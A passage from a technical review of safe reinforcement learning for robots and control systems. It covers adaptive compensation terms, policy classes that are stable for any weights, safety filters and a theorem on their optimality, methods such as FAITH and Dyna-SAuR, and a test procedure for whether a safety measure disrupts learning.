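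The motors also cannot directly cancel some mismatches. On the spring, the motor's push enters the equation for ẋ₂, so it can cancel a disturbance there, which control engineers call a matched disturbance. A disturbance d in the other equation, ẋ₁ = x₂ + d, is unmatched because no push changes ẋ₁ directly. The controller estimates unmatched disturbances but does not try to cancel them. A side wind on a quadrotor is unmatched because the propellers push along a single axis, so the craft has to tilt before it can push back.

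### Results in simulation and on hardware

Cheng and colleagues simulated three machines and kept the settings of the added term fixed across all the tests on each one. A cart-pole policy with the term swung the pole up and balanced it when the cart had six times its normal mass, or when the pole was a third of its normal length. In ten further tests with random changes to the cart and pole, the same policy failed twice, both times after large changes in the pole's mass, which create unmatched disturbances. With the term, a quadrotor stayed close to its ideal path when two propellers lost up to half their effectiveness, or when its mass and inertia were two to five times their normal values. The term also helped in wind, but the quadrotor no longer stayed close to its ideal path.

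The hardware tests used a Pendubot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the first joint only. The controller had to swing both links upright and balance them under six conditions: the unmodified machine, a weaker motor, added masses, two combinations of these changes, and a rubber band pulling on the links. PILCO, which learns a model of the machine and uses it to improve the policy, produced a policy that succeeded in two conditions on its own and in all six with the added term. The term also raised the number of successful conditions from two to five for a policy trained with SAC, and from five to six for a policy trained with SAC under domain randomisation, which varies the simulated machine's properties so that the policy learns to handle the differences.

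The added term probably achieved this while compensating for only part of the mismatch. On the hardware, a was 150 and T was 0.005 seconds, so by the formula above the estimate settles at 47% of a constant mismatch. In the simulations, a was 10 and T was the same, so the estimate settles at 95%.

All the policies succeeded on the unmodified machine with and without the term. Cheng and colleagues take this as some evidence that the term does no harm when the machine matches its model, but a pass-or-fail test would miss a modest loss of performance. They also had to slow the filter for the domain-randomised policy on that machine, because otherwise the links vibrated strongly when upright. That policy already had a high gain, and the term added fast feedback on top of it.

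### What training without the term leaves out

This approach does not protect the machine during training. That is acceptable in a simulator, where a crash does no physical damage. Training on real hardware requires some other protection, which could interfere with learning.

Leaving the term out of training may also leave the policy unprepared for it. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, object that the policy then learns on one set of dynamics and has to work on another. Their four-legged robot has an observer that estimates the difference between the expected and actual torques at its joints. The controller subtracts this estimate from the motor commands and passes it to the policy, both during and after training. The policy trained only on simulated flat ground with at most 3 kg of added mass, yet the real robot carried 11.5 kg, nearly its own weight, and walked over gravel and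 uneven paving. In eleven simulated conditions, its error in following speed commands was 18.1% lower than that of HIMLoco, which infers changes in the dynamics from the robot's motion. HIMLoco does not correct the joint torques, so this figure does not separate the benefit of training with the observer from that of having one.

In *Robust Model Based Reinforcement Learning Using L1 Adaptive Control*, Sung, Karumanchi and colleagues (2024) use a learner that builds a neural-network model of the machine as it trains, and add an L1 term to compensate for whatever the latest model fails to predict. The training data record the action the learner proposed, leaving out the L1 correction, so the model learns how the machine behaves with compensation. In experiments on simulated robots, they switched the term on or off separately in training and testing. Having it on in both phases gave the best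 result in most cases.

The differences were often small compared with the variation between runs. On a running robot without added noise, the average score was 2,589 with the term in both phases and 2,367 without it, but the standard deviations were 955 and 1,274. Adding the term only after training also helped. When Sung and colleagues gave noisy sensors to a policy trained without noise, it scored 1,265 without the term and 1,862 with it.

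These results weaken the case for always keeping a compensating term out of training. The term makes the machine more predictable, which can help the policy learn. The policy should lose little by training without the term if the term cancels a change quickly and almost completely, because the policy then faces nearly the same dynamics it trained on. If much of the change is unmatched, or the filter is slow, training with the term gives the policy a chance to adapt to what remains.

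### Policies that are stable for every weight

Restricting the policy class protects the machine during training as well. Projection layers make every policy safe by changing its unsafe outputs, but a designer can instead build the limit into the formula that produces the action. Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, do this by splitting the action into a magnitude and a direction:

u_t = |M_t(w) + a_t(x₀)| · D_t(x)

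where t counts time steps. The direction D is a neural network that reads the state, and its output never exceeds 1 in size. The magnitude has two parts. M responds to disturbances w, which the controller finds by comparing each new state with the model's prediction. The other part, a, depends only on the starting state x₀ and fades with time. M must be stable, which means that its output fades whenever the disturbances do.

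The stability proof starts from the fact that the push can never exceed the magnitude, which fades once the disturbances do. Furieri and colleagues assume that the machine is stable without the learned policy, so its motion fades as the push fades. The proof holds for any weights of D.

Suppose a machine follows x_t = 0.5x_(t−1) + u_(t−1) and the push has magnitude 2 × 0.9^t. Even if D pushes the wrong way at every step, the sizes of the pushes add up to at most 20. The state's distances from the target then add up to at most 2|x₀| + 40 over all time steps, so the state must converge to the target. If the factor were 1.1 instead of 0.5, the machine would be unstable, and the fading push would soon be too weak to hold it after a disturbance. An unstable machine therefore needs a conventional stabilising controller first, and the MAD policy adds its push to that controller's output.

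With a perfect model and a free choice among all stable systems M, MAD policies include every stabilising policy and no others. In practice the class is smaller, because no known type of network can represent every stable M. An imperfect model shrinks it further. If γ(·) is the largest factor by which a system can amplify its input, the stability proof requires

γ(M) < 1 / (γ(Δ)(γ(F) + 1))

where Δ is the error in the model and F is the machine's response to pushes and disturbances. If γ(F) is 4 and γ(Δ) is 0.1, M can have a gain of up to 2. If γ(Δ) rises to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.4.

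Without a model, the controller cannot reconstruct the disturbances, so only the fading part a remains. In the example, the magnitude is 0.01 at step 50, so the stabilising controller would have to handle a gust at that point almost alone. The learning signal fades too, because changing D changes the push only in proportion to the magnitude. The designer has removed the corrections from training, but the policy class now causes some of the interference by limiting what the learned policy can do late in a run.

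Furieri and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles that had to pass through a narrow corridor without hitting each other or the obstacles. A simple stabilising controller drove the vehicles to their targets but did not prevent collisions. To improve on it, the researchers trained four kinds of policy with DDPG: a MAD policy with a model, a MAD policy without one, a policy that responded only to reconstructed disturbances, and an ordinary neural network with no stability guarantee. They then swapped the vehicles' starting areas to test the policies in an unfamiliar situation. Both MAD policies did much better than the disturbance-only policy in this test, and they came close to the ordinary network's performance with both the original and swapped starting areas. The MAD policy with a model learned faster than the one without.

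Comparing the policies with an unrestricted network is a good way to look for hidden interference, since a harmful restriction should make them perform worse than that network. But this task suits a push that fades over time, because the vehicles need little help once they have arrived. A task with new disturbances throughout each run would be a harder test, especially without a model.

The guarantee covers stability only. The vehicles learned to avoid collisions because the cost function penalised collisions. *Safety-Aware Performance Boosting for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2026) uses the MAD form in a scheme that also guarantees that the machine stays within its safety constraints, whatever the network's weights. This guarantee holds for every starting state in which a certain optimisation problem has a solution.

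### The same guarantee at different prices

The Youla approach, in which a stable system reacts only to prediction errors, gives another class of policies that are stable for any weights. *React to Surprises* extends it to nonlinear machines whose sensors measure only part of the state. The designer supplies a stabilising controller and an observer, which estimates the full state from the measurements. The stable system is a recurrent neural network built to be stable for any weights.

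The paper compares Youla policies with residual policies, in which the network reads the measurements directly. One test used a classic linear problem whose best controller is close to instability. The residual policies varied widely during training and often became unstable. Some that looked stable over the 100-second training runs were unstable in longer tests. The Youla policies improved smoothly to near the optimal cost and stayed stable.

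A designer can also make residual policies stable by limiting how strongly the network may react. In a cart-pole test where the pole's mass was uncertain, the stability condition allowed the residual network less than 1/200 of the gain it allowed the Youla network, and its performance dropped sharply. The Youla network can have more gain because the network's output affects the prediction errors much less than the raw measurements, which makes the feedback loop through the Youla network weaker. Two policy classes with the same stability guarantee can therefore restrict learning by very different amounts.

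The cart-pole test also included unrestricted networks, many of which never learned to stabilise the cart-pole reliably. Those that outperformed the initial controller reached about the same final cost as the Youla policies, but took far longer. On this task, the Youla restriction does not seem to have excluded any better policies that ordinary training would have found.

The guarantee is weaker for nonlinear machines with partial measurements. The paper gives a counterexample in which two runs with the same constant disturbance but different starting states never converge to the same motion, although both stay bounded. According to *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback*, other nonlinear methods of this kind need a machine that is already stable, a controller known to stabilise it from any state, or an observer that converges from any initial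 estimate.

### Choosing among certified gains

The designer can also limit the policy to a finite list of controllers checked beforehand. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a simulated quadcopter that has to fly to a point and hover. At each decision the policy picks feedback gains, which a conventional controller uses to calculate the thrust and torques. A set of states is forward invariant if a machine that starts inside it stays inside. If every controller on the list keeps the same safe set forward invariant, the policy can explore freely, because even a random choice keeps the machine in that set.

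After training, Tsai and colleagues compared the learned policy with versions that made some or all of their choices at random. Each version flew 40 simulated runs of ten seconds.

| Choice of gains | Average score | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Always the learned policy's preferred choice (greedy) | −1872.67 | 26.8 |
| 10% random | −1913.58 | 206.33 |
| 30% random | −2143.43 | 514.78 |
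| Always random | −2352.84 | 987.30 |

No run broke a safety limit. The greedy policy scored 20% better than random choice, so learning made a clear difference within the list. Part of the gap comes from the penalty deducted for each switch. If making 10% of the choices at random does not improve the flying itself, that penalty is at most 0.23 per switch and explains less than half of the gap.

The theorem behind the method is weaker than the safety claim. It proves that the quadcopter is stable under each set of gains if the gains never change, using a different Lyapunov function for each set. It does not cover switching between sets, which can destabilise a machine even when every controller is stable on its own. Suppose a mass of 1 with slight friction has two controllers, which act like springs of stiffness 4 and 1. Released at a distance of 1 under stiffness 4, the mass reaches the target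 at a speed of nearly 2. If the policy then switches to stiffness 1, the mass travels to a distance of nearly 2 on the other side. Switching back to stiffness 4 there and repeating the pattern nearly doubles the swing each time.

A single Lyapunov function that decreases under every set of gains would close this gap. A long enough minimum time between switches would also ensure stability, but the machine might still leave the safe set briefly after a switch. Tsai and colleagues describe a minimum holding time, but the random policy switched about 987 times in 1,000 simulation steps, so any holding time in that comparison must have been very short. The absence of failures in 40 runs with such rapid switching is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence.

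The experiment also cannot show whether the list of gains limits performance, because all four versions choose from the same list. Adding more certified gains and retraining could test this. If the score keeps rising, the original list was limiting the policy. A simulated policy that commands thrust and torque directly would be a broader comparison, as long as it also stays within the safety limits. If it scored clearly higher, the designer's list would be causing some of the interference that corrections would otherwise cause in the training loop.

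## When a safety filter costs nothing in final performance

A short list of certified gains can leave out the best safe controller, but a filter that checks individual actions leaves the best safe policy unchanged if it blocks only actions that no safe policy could take. Oh and colleagues based a theorem on this observation, comparing a policy trained behind a filter with the best policy that never fails.

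### A problem in which failure is never acceptable

The learner has the usual aim of maximising the expected sum of rewards r(s, a), with discount factor γ. Oh and colleagues add a set of failure states and require that

P(the machine never enters a failure state) = 1

This is stricter than the more common requirement, which limits the average amount of violation. A limit of 0.01 crashes per run would allow one run in a hundred to end in a crash.

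The largest safe set, Ω*, is the largest set of non-failure states in which some policy can keep the machine forever. An action taken from a state s in Ω* is safe if every possible next state is also in Ω*, and A_safe(s) is the set of these actions.

No policy can be certain of avoiding failure from a state outside Ω*. If one could, it would keep the machine within the set of states from which it is certain to avoid failure. Adding that set to Ω* would give a larger safe set, which contradicts the definition of Ω* as the largest safe set. A policy is therefore safe throughout Ω* only if it always chooses from A_safe(s).

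A perfect filter φ turns each proposal a into an executed action φ(s, a) and meets two conditions:

φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposal a
φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s)

The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. Projection and switching to a backup controller can both meet it, so the choice between them does not affect the best final performance. Smooth blending fails the second condition because it also changes proposed actions that are already safe.

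The filtered environment is the original one with the filter built in, and the learner records its proposals instead of the executed actions.

### The three claims and their proof

The theorem's first claim is that learning is safe, meaning that the machine never leaves Ω* during training, whatever actions the algorithm proposes. This holds because training starts inside Ω* and every executed action keeps the machine there.

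The second claim is that if an algorithm converges in every environment with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards, it also converges in the filtered environment. This follows because the filtered environment also has fixed dynamics and bounded rewards.

The last claim is that the result is optimal. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible total reward in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter comes within ε of the best safe policy in the original one. To see why, compare the equations for the best attainable value V(s) in the two problems:

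filtered: V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ]
safe actions only: V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the state that follows the executed action. The filter passes every safe action through unchanged and never outputs an unsafe one, so both maxima cover the same executed actions. For example, a state might have two safe actions, worth 5 and 7, and two unsafe ones that the filter replaces with the action worth 5. The four proposals are then worth 5, 7, 5 and 5, and the best is still worth 7.

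Because of discounting, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the optimal values agree in every state of Ω*. The filtered policy's return also equals the return of its executed actions in the original problem, so the same ε applies to both.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The largest safe set, Ω*, must contain at least one state. It must also be closed, and the dynamics and rewards must meet some technical conditions that matter little in practice. The first requirement excludes more machines than one might expect. If wind gusts follow a normal distribution, there is some chance of a gust larger than any given size. When a large enough gust would cause a failure from any state, no policy is safe with probability 1 and Ω* is empty. The designer therefore has to assume that disturbances have a maximum size.

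Every training episode must start inside Ω*. The theorem has nothing to offer a walking robot that starts an episode already falling.

The dynamics and rewards must stay the same over time, and the rewards must be bounded. Motor wear or a change of load breaks the first condition by altering the dynamics, and may also change which states are safe.

The claim that a safety filter does not reduce final performance assumes that the filter is perfect and does not change during training. Exact methods for computing such a filter do not scale beyond about six state variables, according to Oh and colleagues. Filters that learn alongside the policy violate the second assumption until they settle.

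The convergence claim also depends on the algorithm's own conditions, such as suitable learning rates and enough exploration. Recording proposed actions helps with exploration, because the learner then updates the values of blocked actions as well.

Finally, the same filter has to stay on at deployment, because the theorem guarantees good executed actions, not good proposals.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

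Oh and colleagues tested these claims on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for safe learning. In one, a small car with two driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In the other, the car earned reward for driving fast around a circle without crossing the wall. Its sensors gave 72 readings in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for an exact filter.

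They therefore trained a fallback policy to keep the car safe, along with a network that estimates how safe each state is, and used these to build two filters. The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car comes almost to a stop without failing. A stationary car is safe, so this filter should never accept an unsafe action. It may still reject a safe one if the fallback policy cannot stop the car in time.

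They trained a policy with SAC behind each filter, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. They compared the results with SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits average violations. They ran each method five times on each task.

The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in any run. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either method without a filter. On the goal task, both filtered policies performed as well as unfiltered SAC. CPO did much worse in the same number of steps and caught up only with longer training. On the circle task, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and finished with the highest reward. Oh et al. suggest that the filter saved time by removing unsafe exploration, since trying to go fast on that task often leads to hitting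 the wall.

These results support the claim of safe learning more strongly than the claim of optimality. Nobody knows the best safe reward on these tasks, so a filtered policy that matches unfiltered SAC may still fall short of it. On the circle task, the value-based filter also led to a lower final reward than the other filter, although learning had levelled off with both. Either the value-based filter blocked useful safe actions, or SAC settled on a worse policy with it.

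The violation counts also cover only training on the task itself. Training the fallback policy took another 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as training on either task. The same filter works for any task with the same dynamics and failure states, so a designer can train the fallback policy once and use it for several tasks.

### The price of excessive caution

A car is 20 metres from a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v with deceleration b takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the highest safe speed at distance d is

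v = √(2bd) = √(2 × 5 × 20) = 14.1 m/s

A perfect filter intervenes only when the car would exceed this speed. If the designer assumes braking of only 2.5 m/s², the filter limits the car to √(2 × 2.5 × 20) = 10 m/s. It reduces any faster proposal at that point to the same limit, so training cannot recover the difference. If the car follows the limit all the way to the wall, the last 20 metres take 4.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

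The theorem's argument also works for the cautious filter if a smaller set replaces Ω*. Training can find the best policy among those that stay in the smaller set. The final performance lost to caution is the difference in performance between that policy and the best one that stays in Ω*.

Overestimating the car's braking is worse than underestimating it. A filter designed for braking of 7.5 m/s² would allow 17.3 m/s at 20 metres from the wall. If the car could brake at only 5 m/s², it would need 30 metres to stop and would hit the wall at 10 m/s.

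Whether assuming 2.5 m/s² of braking is too cautious depends on the road conditions that can occur. If the surface may become slippery at any moment and reduce braking to 2.5 m/s², a car at 14.1 m/s is not certain to stop in time. The 10 m/s limit is then part of the largest safe set, so the perfect filter enforces it.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much caution reduces performance in a similar problem. A point moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 1 in either direction. It must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward is highest 2 units away, so the best safe policy moves close to the boundary and stops there. They trained policies with PPO behind three filters and compared them with the best safe controller, which they could calculate. One filter used the exact braking limit. The other two ignored the limit on acceleration and capped the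 speed at a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary.

| Controller | Total reward | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO with the exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| PPO with a speed cap of 0.5 × distance | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO with a speed cap of 3 × distance | −187.46 | 0% |

At a distance of 1 from the boundary, the point can brake in time from speeds up to 1.41, but the cautious cap limits it to 0.5 and the loose cap allows 3. The cautious cap lowered the reward by 10% even though the policy had trained with it. The loose cap raised the reward only by letting the point cross the boundary. The exact filter barely lowered the reward. This is better evidence for the optimality claim than the Safety Gymnasium results, because the best safe reward is known here.

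### Why learning can still slow down or stall

The theorem applies to the end of training, for an algorithm that converges. It does not limit how long training takes, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of convergence to future work. Experiments in which a safety filter disrupted learning therefore don't necessarily contradict the theorem. In the cart-pole test by Cao and colleagues, learning stalled with a hard switch to the backup controller, and in Kushwaha and Biron's experiment, four of ten runs failed with a projecting filter.

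A filter can slow learning a great deal without changing the final result. Suppose a motor has 100 possible pushes, of which 10 are safe, and the filter replaces every unsafe push with the same safe one. If the learner explores by proposing pushes at random, it tries each of the other nine safe pushes about once in 100 trials. A learner that proposed only safe pushes would try each of those pushes ten times as often, but both would eventually find the best one.

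Training can still stall before it reaches the best policy. The convergence guarantees that Oh and colleagues cite cover methods such as Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state and action, but not the large neural networks used in most experiments. A gradient method can also converge on a plateau where action aliasing has removed the slope. Its policy is then not close to optimal in the filtered environment, so the optimality claim does not apply. Similarly, Markgraf and colleagues found that their two ways of training with a projection often reached different rewards, although in theory both have the same best possible reward.

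The cart-pole results fit this explanation. AutoSafe used the same backup controller and safe set as the hard switch but earned more reward. As long as the machine stays inside the safe set, a policy behind the hard switch could propose the same actions that AutoSafe executes. It could therefore have earned the same reward, but training did not produce such a policy.

### FAITH: learning to change as little as possible

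For complicated machines, the designer usually has to approximate the perfect filter. Zhang and colleagues' own method, FAITH, learns one from experience without a model of the machine. The designer supplies a harm function h(s), which is positive in unsafe states. A safety critic then learns the worst harm that will follow if the machine takes action a and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

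Q_h(s, a) = max( h(s), min over a′ of Q_h(s′, a′) )

If this value is zero or negative, the action is safe. A second network serves as the filter. It adds a correction to each proposal, and its training minimises

‖u − a‖² + λ max(0, Q_h(s, u) + δ)

where u is the executed action, λ is a weight and δ is a safety margin. The first part keeps corrections small, which makes the filter permissive, and the second penalises unsafe actions.

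The weight λ has to pass a threshold. Suppose the proposal is 4, the safe limit is 2, and Q_h rises by 1 for each unit beyond the limit. Ignoring the margin, λ = 2 gives an executed action of 3, which is unsafe, while any λ of 4 or more gives exactly 2. Zhang and colleagues saw a similarly sharp change on the line task. Only 0.01% of runs were safe with a quarter of their usual maximum λ, but 99.99% were safe with half of it. Doubling the usual maximum kept every run safe and barely lowered the reward.

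The same formula works outside the largest safe set, where the theorem does not apply. If no safe action exists, a large λ makes the filter choose an action whose predicted harm is close to the minimum. With exact minimisation, the predicted harm exceeds the minimum by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between any two actions.

The policy learns with PPO, which compares how likely the new and old policies are to propose each action. The rewards come from runs with the filter on, and the update contains no safety penalty. Like A2C, PPO does not use the filter's slope, so a flat region in the filter cannot block the update directly.

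Zhang and colleagues use a theorem from Oh and colleagues to show that an ideal version of FAITH would find the best safe policy. The real filter is an approximation that changes during training, but these changes seem to do little harm. When Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new policy behind it, the reward on the line task was −221.09, compared with −220.64 for the original method, and 99.98% of runs were safe instead of 100%.

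Leaving the filter out of the policy's training hurt results more, because the policy could not learn to account for the filter's corrections. On a version of the car-circling task, average reward fell from 19.20 to 8.96, and the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%.

### FAITH on a humanoid robot

The largest test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to follow walking commands while keeping its whole body out of protected areas, which represented nearby people. In a harder version, each run began with a push. The table compares FAITH with an unfiltered policy and with two settings of a simpler filter that limits only the commanded walking speed. Each result covers 4,096 runs.

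| Filter | Walking: safe runs | Walking: reward | After a push: safe runs | After a push: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Speed filter, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Speed filter, looser setting | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered reward with about two violations in 4,096 runs. The filter did not necessarily cause the 3% loss, because the unfiltered policy broke the safety rule in a fifth of its runs, and even the best safe policy may earn less than it did. The looser speed filter earned about the same reward as FAITH with roughly 12 violations, even though its policy had never trained with a filter. FAITH's advantage over a well-tuned simple filter was therefore modest on this task.

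After a push, about 600 of FAITH's runs still ended in a violation. Some of these were probably unavoidable, but nobody knows how many because the robot's largest safe set is unknown. The lower reward is easier to explain, because the robot learned to fall away from the protected area when it could not both keep its balance and stay clear of that area. Zhang and colleagues also showed this behaviour on a real robot but did not collect safety statistics there.

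FAITH does not offer the theorem's first guarantee, safe learning. Its safety critic learns partly from unsafe experience in simulation, and the violation figures are for the finished controllers. On the two smaller tasks, Zhang and colleagues reported the safest of three versions saved near the end of training, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

### A filter that loosens as the model improves

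Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, also aim to reduce failures during training. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains seven neural networks to predict the machine's next state and treats their predictions as reliable where the networks agree. It then trains a filter entirely inside this learned model to keep the machine away from failures and from regions where the predictions are unreliable.

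In each state, the filter permits the actions v that satisfy one linear constraint, wᵀv ≥ b. A network sets this constraint by outputting a vector z of length less than 1. The direction of z determines w, and a longer z makes the constraint stricter. For one motor with a range of −1 to 1, z = 0.25 permits actions of −0.5 or more, and z = 0.75 permits only those of 0.5 or more.

The filter network earns a reward of 1 for each step in which the machine stays in the safe and reliable region, and −100 for leaving it. Training maximises

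(expected future filter reward) − c‖z‖

where the constant c sets the penalty for strictness. Among filters that are equally safe, the objective favours the one that blocks the fewest actions. The policy then collects data on the real task behind this filter. The new data improve the model, the reliable region grows, and the next filter can permit more.

Dyna-SAuR records both the action the policy proposes and the action executed after the safety filter's correction. The policy learns from the proposed actions, with the size of the correction subtracted from the reward, while the model learns from the executed actions because those are what moved the machine.

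Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In the first, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a goal 0.7 metres from the end of its track. In the second, a two-legged walker had to move forward without tipping too far or letting its body get too high or too low. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of the three comparison methods, and no more than one failure per run on the cart-pole. Its reward was the highest of the safe methods on the cart-pole and about equal to the best of them on the walker. Infoprop-Dyna, a similar method without a safety mechanism, got more reward on both tasks.

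Without the penalty on strictness, the cart-pole filter still prevented failures well, but the policy earned less reward. The walker policy also earned less, because its filters tended to become too restrictive.

Even with the penalty, the filter is stricter than it needs to be. Eisele and colleagues checked the cart-pole model against the true dynamics and found its predictions accurate over a much larger region than the method treated as reliable. On the walker, the reward stopped improving, and they name as a limitation that the reliable region grows slowly in complex machines. The filter's single linear limit also cannot separate safe pushes in the middle of a motor's range from unsafe ones on both sides.

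The safety guarantee is also weaker than the one in the theorem. Eisele and colleagues allow for unbounded noise, so they aim for a high probability of safety over a limited time, about 100 steps on average, rather than guaranteed safety forever.

Dyna-SAuR also needs data before its filter can work. Its initial model required 30,000 steps on the cart-pole and 4 million on the walker, all collected without safety constraints. The failure counts exclude this stage. On a real machine, the designer would need existing data or another form of protection for it.

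## Testing whether a safety measure has disrupted learning

Final rewards and failure counts measure how well a protected controller works, but not how the safety measure affected the learned policy. To find out, a designer can train policies with and without the measure, then test each one both with and without it. The tests without the measure are best run in a simulator, where failures are harmless.

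### Switching the filter on and off

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. The policy chose the robot's velocity, and a barrier-function filter replaced any unsafe velocity with the nearest safe one. The researchers trained one policy without protection, one with the filter, one with a penalty for unsafe proposals, and one with both. The table gives the share of about 1,000 random layouts in which each policy reached the goal.

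| Protection in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The two policies trained with the filter look equally good while it is on. Switching it off shows that one of them had hardly learned to avoid obstacles. That policy did worse than the one trained without the filter, probably because it never had a collision in training.

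The controller trained with only the penalty performed almost as well as the one trained with both the penalty and the filter when each was tested without the filter. The 0.8-percentage-point difference is smaller than chance variation between layouts would produce. The filter helped more clearly during training, where it prevented violations and sped up learning.

One missing result, the unprotected policy's performance behind the filter, matters to a designer who plans to keep the filter. That policy might also have reached 99%, in which case filtering during training would not have improved the final system. Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison for FAITH. Training behind the filter helped on the line task as well as the car-circling one, raising the average reward from −230.5 to −220.6 and the share of safe runs from 97.5% to 100%.

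The comparison should also change only one thing at a time. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes policies that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, with longer waits counting as better. When the experiment removed run-time assurance, a monitor that overrides unsafe commands, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart-pole. But the experiment also removed the penalty for overrides, so either change could have caused the drop.

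### The test procedure

1. Choose a task in which the measure has to act.
2. Train several policies with the measure and several without it. Use the same network, reward, starting states and tuning effort. If the measure comes with a penalty, train some policies with the penalty alone.
3. At regular intervals, pause training and run every policy with the measure on and with it off, from the same starting states.
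4. In each test, log the return, the violations, the share of steps with a correction and the average size of the corrections. During training, also log the critic's loss and the number of samples needed to reach a set return.
5. Compare the returns with the measure on, and then see what changes when it is off.

An easy task cannot show how a safety measure affects learning when the measure has to act often. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) included a pendulum task in which policies trained with PPO and no protection never triggered the run time assurance. Policies trained with it scored 988 out of 1,000, the same as those trained without it. Cao and colleagues made their cart-pole test harder by moving the task's target away from the backup controller's target.

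The return should exclude penalties, so that policies trained with different penalties remain comparable. Violations need a separate count because a policy can earn a good return while still committing them. In a grid-world test from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the unshielded learner reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

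In healthy training, a safety layer corrects the controller less often as the return rises. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) gives an example with a simulated drifting car. The filter changed the planner's output heavily in an early episode and much less in later ones, and average reward was higher than without the filter.

If the safety measure changes during training, the log should mark each change. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield whose first update, after about 1,000 episodes, caused the reward to drop. The reward recovered as the policy adapted. If the log didn't mark the update, the drop could look like unstable learning.

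### From pattern to cause

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in return closes with training | Slow learning | Train for longer, or start from a better policy |
| A gap in return persists, while the critic's loss stays low | Excess caution or a restricted policy class | Loosen the filter or widen the class in simulation, then retrain |
| Corrections level off while the critic's loss rises | A distorted learning signal | Check which action the learner records, then penalise corrections or blend smoothly |
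| The machine is safe only while the measure is on | Dependence | Keep the measure on, or retrain with a stronger penalty for corrections |
| Corrections fall to zero while violations rise | A cancelled or mistuned term | Check the term's direction, gain and blending weight, and whether the policy opposes it |

An unprotected policy may earn extra return by breaking the safety rule, so the designer should compare returns with the safety measure on. If two policies are both tested with a safety filter on, and the one trained without the filter earns more than the one trained with it, the filter must permit the higher return. The other policy then earns less because of a problem in training, not because the filter is too cautious.

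The critic's loss often rises simply because returns are getting larger, so a rise is more suspicious when returns have stopped improving.

When a policy learns to cancel an added term, the cancellation can be hard to spot because the term may not shrink. The designer can check for it by plotting the policy's output against the term. In the earlier example, where the policy learned to output +2.586x against an added term of −5x, the slope is −0.52, so the policy cancels about half of the term. If the term does fall to zero, that suggests a blending weight or an adaptive gain has faded too far.

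The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate a diagnosis. Five policies learned with a projecting filter and five without, all using the same kind of network. The last five rows describe the policies trained with the filter.

| Illustrative result | 50,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return with filter on, trained without it | 150 | 260 | 370 | 400 |
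| Return with filter on, trained with it | 200 | 290 | 305 | 305 |
| Share of steps corrected | 40% | 28% | 27% | 27% |
| Average size of correction | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Critic loss | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Violations per run, filter on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violations per run, filter off | 30 | 22 | 21 | 21 |

The filtered learners start ahead but then stop improving, and the gap is still growing at the end of training, so slow learning is an unlikely cause. Excess caution can't explain the gap either, because the other policies reach a return of 400 with the same filter. The filter's corrections level off after 100,000 steps, while the critic's loss more than triples and the return hardly changes, which suggests that the learning signal is distorted.

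The next step is to penalise the size of the corrections and retrain. If the return then approaches 400 and the corrections become rarer, the diagnosis was probably right. If nothing changes, the designer should check whether the critic and the policy update use the same kind of action. The policies also depend on the filter, since violations occur when it is off, but this matters only if somebody plans to remove it.

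### When policies become dependent

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, type of assurance and training method. Besides the pendulum, the tasks were docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions. The assurance limited the spacecraft's speed, with a stricter limit close to the target. They tested each trained policy 100 times with the assurance on and 100 times with it off. They call a policy dependent if its return and success drop significantly when the assurance is off.

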